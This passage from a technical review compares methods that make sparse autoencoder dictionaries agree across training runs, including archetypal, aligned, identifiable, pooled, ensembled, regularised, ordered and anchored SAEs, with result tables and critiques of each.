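For example, if the data points are $(2,0)$, $(0,2)$ and $(2,2)$ and their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the decoder vector is their weighted average, $(1.5, 1)$. All such averages together form the data's convex hull, here the triangle with those three corners. An ordinary decoder vector can point anywhere, including directions where there are no data, so restricting it to the hull should leave fewer possible dictionaries. The method changes only the decoder, so it works with TopK, JumpReLU and other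 kinds of SAE.

In practice, the method uses the centres of clusters in the data instead of the individual points. A relaxed version also adds a small correction to each vector, which lets the vector move slightly outside the hull. In the original tests, archetypal SAEs were about as consistent as the older methods, and the relaxed version reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs. Archetypal SAEs were also better at recovering the directions that separate image classes.

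### Archetypal SAEs from random starts

In the original study, every run started with the same dictionary, made up of the cluster centres. Brzozowski and Chung kept the centres but drew the weights $w_{ij}$ and the corrections at random for each run. With the archetypal constraint on Pythia-160M, the average distance between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs ended about half as far apart, at 0.17.

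In a second experiment, they separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. Distances here are averages after one-to-one matching, so lower is better:

| Method | Starting dictionary | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
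| TopK | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

In the last two rows, the distance between runs is zero before training, so the figures show how far the runs drifted apart during training. The runs drifted further apart with the constraint than without it, and reconstruction was worse. In these tests, the shared start accounts for all of the improved agreement.

Brzozowski and Chung used the original code's settings without tuning them, and tested only pictures of rabbits and one layer of one language model. They acknowledge that longer training or other settings could change the result. Centring could also matter. They subtracted the mean activation before clustering, which puts the origin inside the hull, so a weighted average of the centres can point in any direction, though it may be short. Without centring, a large shared offset would put the hull to one side of the origin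 and rule out many directions, so the constraint might have a larger effect. But the offset would also inflate the cosine similarities used to measure agreement. The original paper describes removing the offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

Archetypal SAEs may still be useful for other reasons. For instance, a vector built from data points is easier to relate to examples. On text, however, Gerasimov and colleagues could not get them to reconstruct activations competitively. Someone who only needs similar dictionaries from repeated runs can start an ordinary SAE from cluster centres, with little loss in reconstruction quality.

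### Aligned training

*Aligned Training*, also by Brzozowski and Chung, restricts how each latent's encoder vector relates to its decoder vector. If a latent writes a direction into the reconstruction, it should respond to that direction with the right strength. Suppose an SAE without biases has a single latent, with encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$, and must reproduce an input $a\,d$ with $a>0$. The latent's activation is $a\,(e\cdot d)$, so the output is correct only if

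$$e \cdot d = 1.$$

Brzozowski and Chung call this inner product the alignment score. In public SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, the scores cluster near 0 or 1. Latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in a larger dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) and tended to have better automatic descriptions (a correlation of 0.32).

Aligned training makes every score exactly 1. The optimiser adjusts a free vector $z$, and the encoder vector is the nearest point to $z$ that satisfies the condition. The points $e$ with $e\cdot d=1$ form a flat surface perpendicular to $d$, so the shortest route from $z$ to it runs along $d$:

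$$e = z + \alpha d.$$

Putting this into the condition gives $z\cdot d + \alpha\lVert d\rVert^2 = 1$, and therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - z\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if $d=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $z=(0.5, 0)$, then $z\cdot d=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.7$. The encoder vector is $(0.92, 0.56)$, whose inner product with $d$ is 1. The method needs no extra loss term and has nothing to tune.

Brzozowski and Chung tested it on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and 50 million training tokens. With ReLU SAEs, reconstruction improved at every dictionary size and sparsity level they tried. The share of dead latents fell to nearly zero, compared with about 20% in the smallest ordinary ReLU SAEs. It also fell with TopK and BatchTopK. Weight tying, an older method that makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, also reduced dead latents but worsened reconstruction.

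The consistency test used pairs of TopK SAEs trained with different seeds on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents and 20 active per token. Aligned SAEs were closer to each other than unaligned ones throughout training, and the gap opened early. The paper plots this gap but doesn't give a figure for it.

The explanation for the gain is less certain. Brzozowski and Chung argue that tying each encoder vector to its decoder vector removes the freedom to rotate the dictionary. But the condition fixes only one of the 2,304 dimensions of each encoder vector in Gemma 2 2B, and it can't distinguish between rotated dictionaries. In the earlier example of four latents $u$, $v$, $-u$ and $-v$ in a plane, with equal encoder and decoder vectors, every alignment score stays at 1 under any rotation.

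Better optimisation is a more likely explanation. Fewer dead latents raise the average similarity even if the live latents are no more consistent across runs. Comparing only the live latents would show how much of the gain remains.

### The identifiable SAE on artificial data

Nelson and colleagues change three parts of a TopK SAE to bring it closer to the conditions under which theory predicts a unique answer.

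The first change is a signed TopK, which keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative, so the autoencoder doesn't need pairs of latents that point in nearly opposite directions.

The second is the penalty that keeps active latents closer to perpendicular. For each input, they take the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest encoder values, ignoring signs. For decoder vectors of length one, the penalty is equivalent to

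$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j\in S\\ i\neq j}} \cos^2(d_i,d_j).$$

$R$ is zero if the vectors are perpendicular and 0.81 for two vectors with a cosine of 0.9. For 80 random vectors in 768 dimensions, it would average about $79/768 \approx 0.10$. On Pythia-160M, the penalty lowered $R$ from 0.183 to 0.114, so latents that are likely to fire together became almost as close to perpendicular as random vectors.

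The third change is the five-step encoder. Nelson and colleagues call the SAE with only the first two changes iSAE and the SAE with all three iSAE-ME.

They trained each type with different seeds, using 4,096 latents and 40 active per input. One artificial dataset has concepts in random directions, and the other has clusters of similar concepts. Code overlap is again the share of active latents that two runs have in common:

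| Data | Method | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Clustered concepts | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 |
| | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 |

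Signed activations produce most of the improvement in the dictionary, but the codes become nearly identical only with the five-step encoder. The penalty makes no difference with random concepts, which are already almost perpendicular, but it helps somewhat when concepts are clustered.

These data favour the new design, because the concepts' true strengths are negative as often as positive. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents for each such concept, so 4,096 latents are too few for 4,096 concepts.

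### The identifiable SAE on real activations

On real activations, the full design loses its advantage:

| Model | Method | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | Signed TopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
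| | Signed TopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Using signed activations alone gives the most consistent dictionaries on both Pythia and DINOv2, but slightly worse reconstruction. On Pythia, it also gives the most consistent codes. Adding the penalty lowers code overlap on Pythia but raises it on DINOv2. The five-step encoder version reconstructs best but scores below ordinary TopK on both dictionary and code consistency.

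The result depends partly on how one compares codes. Code overlap counts a weak latent as much as a strong one. Nelson and colleagues also measured the distance between two runs' codes relative to the codes' length, which gives more weight to strong latents. On Pythia, that distance was 0.30 for iSAE-ME and 0.49 for TopK, so iSAE-ME's strong latents agreed better even though fewer of its latents overlapped. On DINOv2, the distances were about equal for the two methods.

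Greater consistency didn't make these SAEs more useful in every test. On Pythia, ordinary TopK scored highest, at 0.381, on removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier by setting latents to zero. iSAE scored 0.348, signed TopK 0.330 and iSAE-ME 0.293. Nelson and colleagues suggest that this test may favour ordinary TopK, because zero clearly means that a concept is absent only if activations can't be negative. All four scored nearly the same on detecting known concepts. Training iSAE-ME on 512 million Pythia activations took about five hours, compared with four for TopK.

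### Pooling latents that recur

Gerasimov and colleagues build a new dictionary from those of several finished runs, without changing the training method. They go through the latents of all the runs in turn and keep one only if its cosine similarity to every latent already kept is below 0.7. For each latent in this pool, they estimate the probability that a run contains it. They then initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 most probable latents and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

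On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents in the new dictionary fell as the team added source runs. A modest number of runs was enough because a latent that appears in 5% of runs has only a 0.05% chance of appearing in at least three of four, while one that appears in 95% of runs has a 98.6% chance.

There are also enough recurring latents to fill a dictionary. In a single GPT-2 run, 52% of latents were stable and another 38% recurred in roughly 60% of runs. Because each run misses some of the second group, a large pool contains more of them than any one run does, at least $0.38/0.6 \approx 63\%$ of a dictionary. Adding the stable latents gives more than a full dictionary without any unstable ones.

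After the brief training, the pooled SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least probable latents did worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same number of tokens. The pooled SAE was slightly better at detecting concepts from a single latent (0.673 vs. 0.656), and its latents had better automatic descriptions (0.850 vs. 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests that remove latents to change what a classifier can detect.

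Other ways of reducing instability cost more accuracy. Since unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, Gerasimov and colleagues tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. If $r$ is the error and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, the loss is

$$r^\top(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

With $\alpha=0$, the loss is the ordinary squared error, and raising $\alpha$ gives more weight to directions with little variation. Higher values of $\alpha$ could reduce the share of unstable latents, but explained variance dropped substantially.

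Pooling is partly circular, since the team selects latents that recur and then reports that they recur. A stronger test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them after their final training. That training matters because it made some of the selected latents less likely to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues take this to suggest that less stable directions can help reconstruction. Pooling also discards any rare but important latent that most runs miss.

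### Ensembles

A simpler way to use several runs is to keep all their latents. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, average the reconstructions of $J$ SAEs trained from different starting weights:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\hat{x}^{(j)}.$$

Averaging the reconstructions from $J$ runs is the same as placing their dictionaries side by side and dividing every activation by $J$, because each reconstruction is a weighted sum of decoder vectors. Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies from run to run, but a feature that every run finds has $J$ latents in the combined dictionary.

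To avoid these duplicates, Gadgil and colleagues also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. The final reconstruction is the sum of all the SAEs' outputs. Boosting has to train and run the SAEs one after another, whereas simple averaging can run them in parallel.

They tested both ensembling methods on three language models, including Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with 800 million training tokens. They compared each ensemble with a single larger SAE that had the same total number of latents and similar sparsity. The ensembles reconstructed the activations better and were more consistent between repeated runs. They also did better at detecting concepts and removing unwanted correlations.

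The consistency result could arise without the individual SAEs agreeing more. Paulo and Belrose found counterparts for 42% of a run's latents in one other run, and for about 65% in at least one of eight other runs. Matching against an ensemble of those eight would therefore find many more counterparts without any latent changing. Giving the comparison SAE as many latents as the ensemble only partly corrects for this, because larger single SAEs tend to agree less between runs.

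Pooling SAEs gives a more compact result than ensembling them. An ensemble of eight SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, would have 131,072 latents and 512 active per token. A pooled SAE keeps the size and sparsity of a single SAE but loses the latents found in only a few runs.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, add the sum of the squared weights to the loss as a penalty, a standard way to discourage overly complex solutions. They fix every decoder vector at length one, so the penalty effectively acts only on the encoder.

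The experiment used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of the live latents passed a strict test on both encoder and decoder vectors. With it, about 35% did. But the penalty also made about 90% of the latents collapse, leaving 1,699 live latents in the SAE examined most closely. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the percentage, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

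The smaller dictionary alone could explain the result. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would largely learn the same features, but they didn't train one. The starting figure of under 2% is also far below the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M with a similar test, so a better-trained SAE might gain less from the penalty.

Steering the model with one latent succeeded in 13.0% of trials for the penalised SAE and 6.3% for the ordinary SAE. These figures include only latents with a valid automatic description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the penalised SAE did.

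### Putting latents in order

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) extends the Matryoshka SAE, in which a few nested dictionaries must each reconstruct the activation. The ordered SAE treats every active latent as the end of its own nested dictionary. During training, nested dropout cuts the list of latents at a random point, and the latents before the cut must reconstruct the activation on their own. The paper proves that this recovers ordered features in a special case, and reports more consistent features on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M.

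Ordering the latents can help runs agree because it can determine the latents' directions. Fixing the order alone would add little, since matching already ignores it. Suppose the data lie in a plane and have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. Two latents with signed activations can reconstruct every point however the pair is rotated. If the first latent must also minimize the error when used alone, it has to point along the axis with more variance, where it leaves an error of 1. At 45 degrees, the error would be 2.5. If the variances were equal, every direction would leave the same error, so the order would not determine the direction.

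Runs can agree on a direction that matches no feature. Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart, have strength 1 and never occur together, and one is slightly more common. A TopK SAE with two latents uses one at a time, and its loss gives equal weight to reconstruction with only the first latent available and reconstruction with both available. The best first latent then points about 15 degrees away from the more common feature, towards the other, because it also has to reconstruct the other feature when the second latent is unavailable. Every run that finds the best solution would agree on this direction.

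### Anchoring latents to known features

Feature anchoring uses outside information instead. Tang and colleagues choose $m$ known directions, one for each of the first $m$ latents, and add a penalty for moving away from them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lVert e_i - \tilde{w}_i\rVert_2^2 + \lVert d_i - \tilde{r}_i\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, $\tilde{w}_i$ is the known direction in the input, and $\tilde{r}_i$ is its direction in the output. The method also works for transcoders and crosscoders, because they have encoders and decoders too.

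On their benchmark with 1,000 known features, they measured whether anchoring some features helped to recover the others:

| Method | Recovered | Recovered with anchoring | Average best similarity | Average with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.205 | 0.246 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0% | 0% | 0.237 | 0.333 |
| TopK SAE | 84.9% | 87.6% | 0.983 | 0.986 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 84.8% | 89.4% | 0.981 | 0.988 |
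| Matryoshka SAE | 83.7% | 87.3% | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| Transcoder | 23.6% | 25.1% | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Crosscoder | 56.4% | 57.7% | 0.940 | 0.941 |

Anchoring adds 3 to 5 percentage points for the TopK family of SAEs and about 1 for transcoders and crosscoders. In a separate test of ReLU SAEs with 100 anchors, recovery rose from zero to 100% with 800 features and from zero to 85.5% with 1,000. The 85.5% is hard to reconcile with the 0% in the main comparison, though the two tests may have used different settings.

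Tang and colleagues also tried real image representations from CLIP. The true features there are unknown, so they used the average representation of each of 1,000 image classes as a substitute and anchored 30 latents to 30 of these averages. The share of class averages that a TopK SAE recovered rose from zero to 24%. But if the averages share a large offset, the anchored latents would also lie close to many of the other averages. Repeating the test on centred data would show how much of the improvement comes from the offset.

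These tests measure whether an SAE finds known features, which is more informative than measuring agreement between runs but isn't the same. If every run has the same anchors, the anchored latents will agree almost by definition. Recovery scores give only indirect evidence of whether the remaining latents agree better too.

### Training on the model's own text

SAE training usually uses web text, some of which may be unlike anything the model would write. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) instead uses text the model generates when given only the token that marks the start of a text, so the training data follow the model's own predictions. The researchers trained pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds on this text and, for comparison, on other datasets.

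Gerasimov and colleagues cite the work as evidence that model-generated text improves agreement between runs. Such text may help by excluding inputs that the model represents poorly. It may also be less varied, with fewer rare features that could differ between runs. In that case, an SAE trained on it might miss features that appear only when a user writes something the model would rarely write itself. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing an SAE trained on generated text with one trained on other text, using the same unusual texts for both.

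### Agreement that says nothing about the model

It is easy to make runs agree without learning anything about the model. If every run used the same random decoder and never updated it, the dictionaries would be identical regardless of the data.

Mutual Feature Regularization, which Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features, as Jedryszek and Crook describe it. Because the loss rewards agreement within the group, that agreement isn't independent evidence that separate runs find the same features. A fairer test would compare two groups trained separately.

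A constraint can push every run towards the same wrong answer even when the runs start from different points, as in the example of the ordered latents. On a real model, researchers can check whether removing a shared latent has the effect they would expect from its description.

| Method | What it constrains | Cause of variation it addresses | Main cost | Tested from different starting weights? |
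|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE | Decoder vectors must be averages of data points | Several dictionaries fit equally well | Worse reconstruction, especially on text | Only in the later ablation, where it agreed less than TopK |
| Aligned training | Each latent's encoder and decoder vectors have an inner product of 1 | Training stops at worse solutions, with dead latents | Almost none | Yes |
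| Identifiable SAE | Latents active together should be nearly perpendicular; activations may be negative | Several dictionaries or codes fit equally well | About 25% more training time for the full version | Yes; the full version agreed less than TopK on most measures with real data |
| Pooling | The starting dictionary contains only the most frequently recurring latents | Runs end at different solutions | Several training runs; loses rare latents | Yes, for the source runs |
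| Ensembling | Nothing; it joins whole dictionaries | Each run finds only some of the features | Several training runs; many more latents | Yes |
| Weight regularisation | The size of the encoder weights | Spare latents settle differently in each run | About 90% of latents collapse | Yes |
| Ordered latents | The first latents must reconstruct the input alone | Order, and some rotations | May pull early latents away from the true features | Yes |
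| Feature anchoring | Some latents must stay near known directions | Several dictionaries fit equally well | Requires known features | No; it tested recovery of known features |
| Model-generated text | The training data | Data that don't suit the model | Generating the text; may miss unusual inputs | Yes |
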